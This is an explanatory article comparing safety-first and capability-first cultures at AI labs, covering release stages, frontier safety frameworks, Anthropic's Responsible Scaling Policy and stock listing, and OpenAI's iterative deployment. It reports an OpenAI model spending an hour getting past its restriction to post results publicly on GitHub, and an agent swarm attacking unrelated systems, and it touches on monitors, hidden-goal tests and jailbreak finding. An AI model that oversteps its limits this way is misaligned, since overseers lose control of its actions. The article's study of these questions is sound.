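# Safety-first and capability-first cultures in AI labs, and how they affect decisions to release models

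## What safety culture means and how a lab decides to release a model

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, mostly decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to release. These decisions depend heavily on a lab's safety culture, meaning the shared norms and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals, such as meeting a launch date. Writers often contrast safety-first labs, which hold a model back until there is evidence that it is safe enough, with capability-first labs, which build or release a model unless there is evidence that it is too dangerous. No lab fits either description completely.

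Most of the debate concerns three labs. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and works at the frontier of AI in the hope of setting safety standards there. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) benefits all of humanity, according to its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). It releases models in steps to learn from their use. Google DeepMind, a research laboratory inside Google, makes the Gemini models and stresses scientific caution while supplying one of the world's largest product companies.

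### Where the idea of safety culture comes from

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and it spread before anyone had agreed on what it meant. To settle its meaning, the advisers defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety, as an overriding priority, gets the attention it warrants. They considered sound procedures insufficient because staff can follow them mechanically. They also said a plant's operator should put safety above production targets and project schedules whenever they conflict, and should employ enough people to do the work without rushing.

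Chernobyl showed why schedules matter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, recounts how the plant delayed a safety test for many hours, into the night, because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognise the hazard the delay had created.

The IAEA's advisers expected everyone in the industry to agree readily with their definition of safety culture and answer, "But this is what we do already". This worried them, so they recommended looking for tangible signs of a safety culture and using them to test the underlying attitudes.

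An organisation's culture is hard to identify from what it displays or says about itself. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein (2010), an organisational psychologist at MIT, separates three levels of culture. Artifacts are what a visitor can see or hear, including an organisation's charter, its organisation chart and its published list of values. Espoused values are what members say they believe in. Basic assumptions are beliefs so taken for granted that anyone who questions them seems foreign or crazy. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. For example, the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian pyramids were tombs, while the Maya pyramids were temples as well as tombs. Espoused values can also mislead, because some are only aspirations. Hewlett-Packard advertised teamwork as part of "The HP Way", but engineers in its computer division found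 that they had to compete to get ahead.

In Schein's terms, almost everything the public sees of an AI lab's attitude to risk is an artifact or an espoused value. A safety policy is an artifact, and the caution a chief executive professes in an essay is an espoused value. If staff take it for granted that an unresolved test delays a launch, that is an assumption, and outsiders learn about it mainly when a test is still unresolved as a launch approaches. According to Schein, assumptions form when a solution works repeatedly and people stop treating it as a hypothesis. A lab that has released many models without a disaster can come to assume that releasing is safe, though nobody ever decided so. This resembles what sociologists call normalisation of deviance, in which people accept departures from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. A lab that delays a launch and loses few customers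 may similarly learn that delaying does it little harm.

The IAEA later used the same three levels in its own guidance. *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture* (Packer, 2002) found that the nuclear industry knew a good deal about artifacts and espoused values but lacked an understanding of the assumptions. Schein himself grew sceptical of the term "safety culture". In a paper for an IAEA meeting, *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014), he argued that safety is a goal, whereas a culture belongs to a group, and that most organisations contain several groups with different assumptions. Executives worry about money, engineers try to design human error out of the system, and operators cope with the surprises that remain. He concluded that "there is no ideal safety culture". Researchers, product managers and security staff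 at an AI lab may likewise disagree about what counts as an acceptable risk, so "the lab's culture" is always a simplification.

Kroll and colleagues also warn against trying to fix the problem by decree. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their account, culture makes certain actions possible, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but people still have to take those actions and the organisation has to accept the downsides. Appointing an official critic is a poor substitute, because experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. Permission to object is not enough to prevent an accident either. They argue that safety depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive, so that nobody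 has to win the argument again each time.

### The stages of a release

Since 2023 labs have put part of such an agreement in writing, in frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 could. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave them for halting development.

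These frameworks began as voluntary documents. They have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets the developer define the thresholds. In aviation, by contrast, a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also finds that AI developers often omit a safety margin, an allowance for the chance that a test has underestimated the model or that a safeguard will fail.

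The procedure differs between labs, but a release usually goes through the following stages, some of which overlap.

**Training.** The lab trains the model, first on large amounts of text and then by rewarding it for completing tasks, a method known as reinforcement learning. A model that can run programs can do damage even during training, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) starts with keeping models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. By this stage someone has usually begun to plan a launch date. Who sets the date matters a great deal, because if commercial staff fix it before the tests are complete, the testers get only the time that is left. Kroll and colleagues describe this as a common pattern across industries, in which managers cut safety margins to catch up when a project falls behind.

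**Capability tests.** Testers measure whether the model has reached a threshold. They have to draw out its best performance, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of underestimating the model's abilities by a large margin to be low. Norms also affect how a lab responds to an unwelcome result. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. Interest rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

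**Internal use.** The lab's own staff and systems start using the model, often before any outsider can. Ziosi and colleagues report that much less is known about how labs decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release, and they cite researchers who suspect that formal controls may be largely absent. This lack of knowledge matters because labs often use their most advanced systems internally first.

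**Safeguards.** Engineers build protections to match the capabilities that the testers found: filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). Someone then has to judge whether the protections are good enough, which is usually less exact than testing capabilities.

A group of specialists weighs the evidence and advises the executives. According to OpenAI, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

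**Decision.** Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can accept or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the labs' policies, gave OpenAI 75% for the clarity of its protocol for these decisions and 0% for having a risk committee at management level, because OpenAI mentioned none. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* was on the way, so these details may change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, with extra approvals in some cases. These documents identify who makes the final decision, but they don't show how often executives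 reject advice or how often advisers soften it because they expect a rejection.

**Publication.** The lab publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card normally comes out with the model, so outsiders can examine the argument for release only after the executives have acted on it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

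After release, the lab monitors the model for misuse and for failures that the tests missed. It can strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The choice of release date matters less if the lab is willing to withdraw a popular product.

### Who has to prove what

The two tendencies differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under a safety-first default, the people who want to release a model must show that it is safe enough, while under a capability-first default, the people who want to stop a release must show that the model is too dangerous. Doubt therefore counts against release under the first default and in favor of it under the second.

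Several researchers have argued for putting the burden of proof on the developer. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024) propose requiring developers of high-risk AI to present evidence that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The usual format for such evidence is a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that labs commit to withholding future models until a safety case has passed internal review. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful, because engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and a well-written safety case may create a false sense of safety when it cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of.

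An invented example shows how much the default can matter. Two labs, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model and want to know whether it would help an untrained person carry out a hazardous laboratory procedure. Both have written the same threshold into their frameworks: a rise of 25 percentage points in the success rate counts as dangerous. Each lab recruits 40 people for a trial with a harmless substitute task. Twenty of them use the internet alone, and five succeed. The other twenty also have the model, and nine succeed. The success rate has gone from 25% to 45%, a rise of 20 points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval is wide:

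$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{20}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.29$$

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 49. Alder, which is safety-first, holds the model back because it has not ruled out a rise of 25 points. Birch, which is capability-first, releases because it has not demonstrated a rise of that size. Neither lab has misread the data or broken its own framework, because neither framework covered an inconclusive result.

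The two defaults also give people different reasons to do more testing. If the model's real effect is a rise of 10 points, a trial that measured exactly that would need roughly 70 people in each group before its confidence interval excluded a rise of more than 25. At Alder, the managers who want to launch have good reason to pay for the larger trial. At Birch, only the safety staff need it, and the product is already on sale by the time they finish. Birch has less incentive to test well because a small, noisy test permits a launch there, whereas it delays one at Alder. The drawback of Alder's rule is that it withholds a useful product even if the model turns out to give no help at all, and for some dangers no affordable trial would settle the question.

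Labs facing this kind of ambiguity have not always acted as their reputations suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It released the model despite this doubt and published an additional report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. OpenAI, which critics more often call capability-first, was planning by December 2025 as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg). In 2026 it first judged that its model Astra *might* reach "Critical", the most serious threshold for cyberattacks, then ran further evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did. That same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier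 AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put a burden of proof on the developer well before release.

All three labs claim to put safety first, and each would reject the capability-first label. Anthropic calls reducing the risks from its models a top priority, OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution", and Google DeepMind has made safety cases part of its framework. People also disagree about which choices count as safety-first. A defender of OpenAI would say that releasing models in steps is a safety policy because it lets the lab find problems while they are small. A critic of Anthropic would say that training some of the most powerful models in the world is already a capability-first choice. It is more useful to ask where a lab puts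 the burden of proof for a particular risk at a particular stage. The same lab may demand proof of safety before it releases a model that could help with biological weapons, but ask for much less before its own engineers start using that model.

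## Anthropic's position: lead the field in order to set its standards

Anthropic trains some of the world's most capable AI models while warning that such models could cause a catastrophe. It set out its case for doing both in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, developed that case further in two essays in the autumn of 2026.

### Why a cautious lab would build powerful models

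In the mid-2010s, some of Anthropic's future founders noticed that larger AI systems were consistently more capable. In 2019, several of them worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more size and training data. They came to think that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, and they knew of no reliable way to make very powerful systems behave well. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that abstaining from building AI would not help much, because it would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

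The founders reasoned that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful people should be working on the strongest models. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers against a set of written principles. Researchers also need to see how a safety method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

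Amodei's September essay offers some support for this in hindsight. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong. Still, studying frontier models doesn't necessarily require building them. The evaluator METR has assessed Anthropic's models and internal data without training a frontier model of its own. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was that research alone isn't enough, and that somebody has to build an organisation that knows how to put the latest safety research into real systems quickly.

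The founders also said what would prove them wrong. They divided the possibilities into optimistic scenarios, in which existing safety techniques are largely sufficient, intermediate ones, in which catastrophe is possible but hard work can prevent it, and pessimistic ones, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe and so nobody should develop it. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. It promised to assume that it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It conceded, however, that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

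At first, Anthropic was wary of speeding up its rivals. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. Under this early argument, Anthropic had to be close enough to the frontier to study it, but did not have to be ahead of everyone else.

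### The race to the top

Amodei's newer argument for leading the field is that Anthropic can press rivals to adopt safer practices by showing that those practices are workable and attractive. Anthropic calls this the race to the top. In the September essay, he presents it as a middle way between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. Under this plan, Anthropic would build carefully and still succeed commercially, which would make companies compete on safety.

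*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, gives the clearest account of the mechanism. Other companies can copy a safety technique once Anthropic has published it. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Responsible practices also attract talented staff. When a candidate joins because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

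This account of how a small company could influence larger ones is plausible, since every lab competes for the same few researchers. But it is one executive's recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the dynamic but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever the company is known for, because it hires for cultural fit. Rivals may then get a false impression of what matters to recruits.

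Some evidence for Amodei's account can be checked independently. Anthropic published its frontier safety framework in September 2023, and by 2025 METR could compare the frameworks of twelve companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. The order of events fits his account, although pressure from governments and customers could have produced the same result.

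Amodei acknowledges a tension between two effects of leading the field: a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. By September he had decided that the field was moving too fast, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He had also been alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

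Amodei proposes slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, which he calls pacing the frontier. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thought the other two required cooperation, partly because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

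### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic puts this philosophy into practice mainly through its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest in early December. It is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

Since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, the policy has had two lists of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the two lists are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

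Anthropic's own plan differs from the industry standard on automated AI research. Under that standard, a developer needs a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal and misuse a model, and that even a malicious insider could not do great harm with it. Anthropic suggests that this would require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Its own plan is to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, test its models for hidden goals, and pursue ambitious security research. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic doesn't promise that together they will meet the industry standard.

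The main document in the process is the Risk Report. It covers every publicly available model, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic doesn't necessarily publish a new report with each release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if a released model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

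Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Another is that, if they did, Anthropic's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The reassurance therefore has to come mostly from the first of these two, which relies partly on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's own alignment tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

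Internal experts draft each report, and other staff look for gaps and weak reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any deployment or development that depends on it may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

Anthropic might conclude that AI was imposing a high risk on the world, but want to proceed because rivals' models were just as dangerous and its own would add little. The board and the Trust would both have to approve the report only if that reasoning played a major role. This extra check is sensible because every company in a race can make the same excuse, but Anthropic itself judges whether the reasoning has played a major role.

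The Responsible Scaling Officer puts the policy into practice, interprets it, proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts against it, and shares the final say on releases. This gives one person the authority to enforce the policy, but the same person interprets the rules and helps decide whether a model has satisfied them. Anthropic has some checks on this role. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

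**The Frontier Safety Roadmap** is a list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes them as public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

One of the first goals, which Anthropic set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, or tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The comparison gave the team a definite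 result to beat, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the test and judged the result itself.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at any time. It approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. By then the executives will usually have made their decision, so a critical review can more easily embarrass the company or change its next decision than prevent the current one. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete reviews before the report reaches the board.

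### A threshold that Anthropic has now crossed

The automated-research threshold shows how much judgement the system still involves. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company can also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, a ninefold improvement in all. At double the pace, a year would bring

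$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

times. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR used the private version of the Risk Report to calculate a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean roughly a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

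On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner found the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock listing, but not in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast is the cautious choice, because the research behind an acceleration has already happened by the time it shows up in benchmarks. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and METR could examine only some of Anthropic's and could not publish them.

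The policy requires Anthropic to delay a model that meets the threshold only in certain competitive situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that argument, Anthropic must at least match their precautions before it continues.

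These conditions follow from Anthropic's view of competition. When it leads, it has room to slow down and an obligation to use that room. Outsiders would most want someone to slow down in a close race, but Anthropic has no obligation to do so if its rivals are careless. It says it would still strongly consider pausing.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep investors from having final control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove directors. Their power grew in stages, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*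 (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, reports that they can elect a majority of the board. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The trustees' power to choose directors is strong but slow to take effect. They could replace directors who tolerated a release they disliked, but they have no general right to approve a model before launch. The RSP gives them more direct powers, several of which are recent. They have been able to request external reviews and approve the reviewers only since April 2026.

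Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Alongside the listing, the prospectus provided for two new classes of shares that carry votes but pay their holders nothing. One belongs to a company controlled by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The other gives employees votes on a limited set of matters.

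New investors therefore cannot outvote the founders or take the board from the Trust. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust is well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. On his reading, Anthropic's caution depends mainly on the founders' intentions. Public investors can still exert pressure without votes, since a falling share price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares.

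The listing has made Anthropic more open in at least one respect. A company is legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to disclose awkward facts. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. It disclosed the threshold determination in the next amendment.

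### Objections and replies

Mowshowitz accepts that the race to the top exists but thinks it does too much harm to be justified. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on standards, Anthropic induces others to compete on both. This would be worthwhile if the standards at the top were good enough to prevent a catastrophe, but he considers them woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei himself concedes that a company can raise standards without being in first place. If so, leading the field brings less benefit than it appears to, without any less acceleration.

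Amodei replies that the safety of AI depends on how people build it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Much of their disagreement depends on whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe at all. People who think it can will want the most careful engineers to lead, even if the field moves somewhat faster as a result, while people who doubt it will think that better practices mostly make a fatal project run more smoothly and that the lost time does more harm.

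The prospectus strengthens the objection. Mowshowitz reads it as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that companies should pursue this process very carefully, if at all. A company that believes its commercial survival depends on the process will probably let that belief influence its decisions, even if it also believes the process should be restrained.

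On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central charge was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, criticised Anthropic on the same ground, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report. The organisers of the statement also cited the dropped pause commitment. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers included both safety researchers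 and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can hardly have shared one view of how dangerous AI is, but they could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings.

Anthropic's best answer, given in the RSP, is that if one developer stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. That is a reason to continue, but it doesn't rebut the charge, because a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe in absolute terms. Anthropic draws this distinction itself when it promises to acknowledge serious risks from its models even where they add little to the risk from other developers' models. The argument also depends on rivals being less careful, and Anthropic wrote in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

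Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both steps went further than Mowshowitz had expected. He had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would do little pacing on its own beyond admitting embedded evaluators.

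In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei being the one to propose a slowdown. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal, and Karpf does not think the industry should police itself. Amodei accepts much of this. In November he called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of self-improvement, and said that any federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm merely by complying with such laws. Until legislators act, Anthropic's executives still decide how cautious the $1.5 trillion company will be.

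## OpenAI's position: release in steps and learn from use

OpenAI's main answer to the risks of powerful AI is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models so that real use reveals problems while the stakes are lower. Anthropic argues that a careful lab has to build frontier models to study them. OpenAI adds that a lab can't learn enough by studying a model in private, because some problems appear only when people use it.

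### How OpenAI came to this view

OpenAI was more guarded at first. In its Charter of April 2018, a short statement of principles, it promised to work to distribute AI's benefits broadly, but it expected to publish less of its research over time because of safety and security concerns. It acted on that expectation in February 2019 by withholding the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It instead released a version about a twelfth the size, followed by two larger versions in May and August while it and outside researchers looked for signs of abuse. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

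Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. The lack of misuse doesn't settle whether they were right, since nobody could have known the result beforehand. But the staged release limited what OpenAI could learn. Each time, OpenAI put the model's weights on the internet, where it could not see how people used them or take them back. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, through its own servers instead, which let it watch for abuse and cut off customers. Most of what OpenAI now calls learning from use depends on that arrangement.

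By 2025 OpenAI attributed its treatment of GPT-2 to an earlier view of how artificial general intelligence would arrive. If it was going to arrive in one sudden jump, OpenAI said, it made sense to treat a model with far more caution than its abilities warranted, because a lab could only rehearse for the jump. OpenAI had since come to expect a series of gradually more capable systems, and argued that in that case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

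The argument for releasing in steps rests partly on the limits of testing. OpenAI concedes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its test conditions will never perfectly match actual use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A lab's testers can't think of everything that millions of users will try. Releasing weaker models first also limits the harm a flaw can do and gives engineers a concrete case to fix. A lab that skipped this step might first discover the same flaw in a much more powerful model.

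OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt, and that people adapt better by living with weak systems than by reading predictions about strong ones. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarks on how little daily life changed when computers learned to hold a conversation, a milestone people had discussed for decades. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to proceed in the same way, by adopting safeguards on which there is already consensus and strengthening them with experience. The calm arrival of chatbots is some evidence that gradual release works, but it is much weaker evidence that it will work for systems that can break into other computers.

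OpenAI's best recent example comes from the first half of 2026, when it gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In one test, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then posted the results on the public website GitHub, following the task's general instructions. Earlier models had given up on that step.

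After this and similar incidents, OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

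This incident is a good argument for iterative deployment, because existing tests had missed the problem and limited use exposed it. But OpenAI could not undo the posting. Although it quickly closed the GitHub submission, other people had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries in the same public contest cited it. The leak did no harm because the method was just a better way to train a small language model. If the model had posted something dangerous, closing the page would have done just as little to stop it from spreading.

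### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, deals with harms too severe for a lab to learn from by letting them happen. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what existing tools allow, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition identifies dangers for which a lab can't release a model, notice the damage and repair it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

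The framework tracks three kinds of capability and gives each two thresholds.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
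| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

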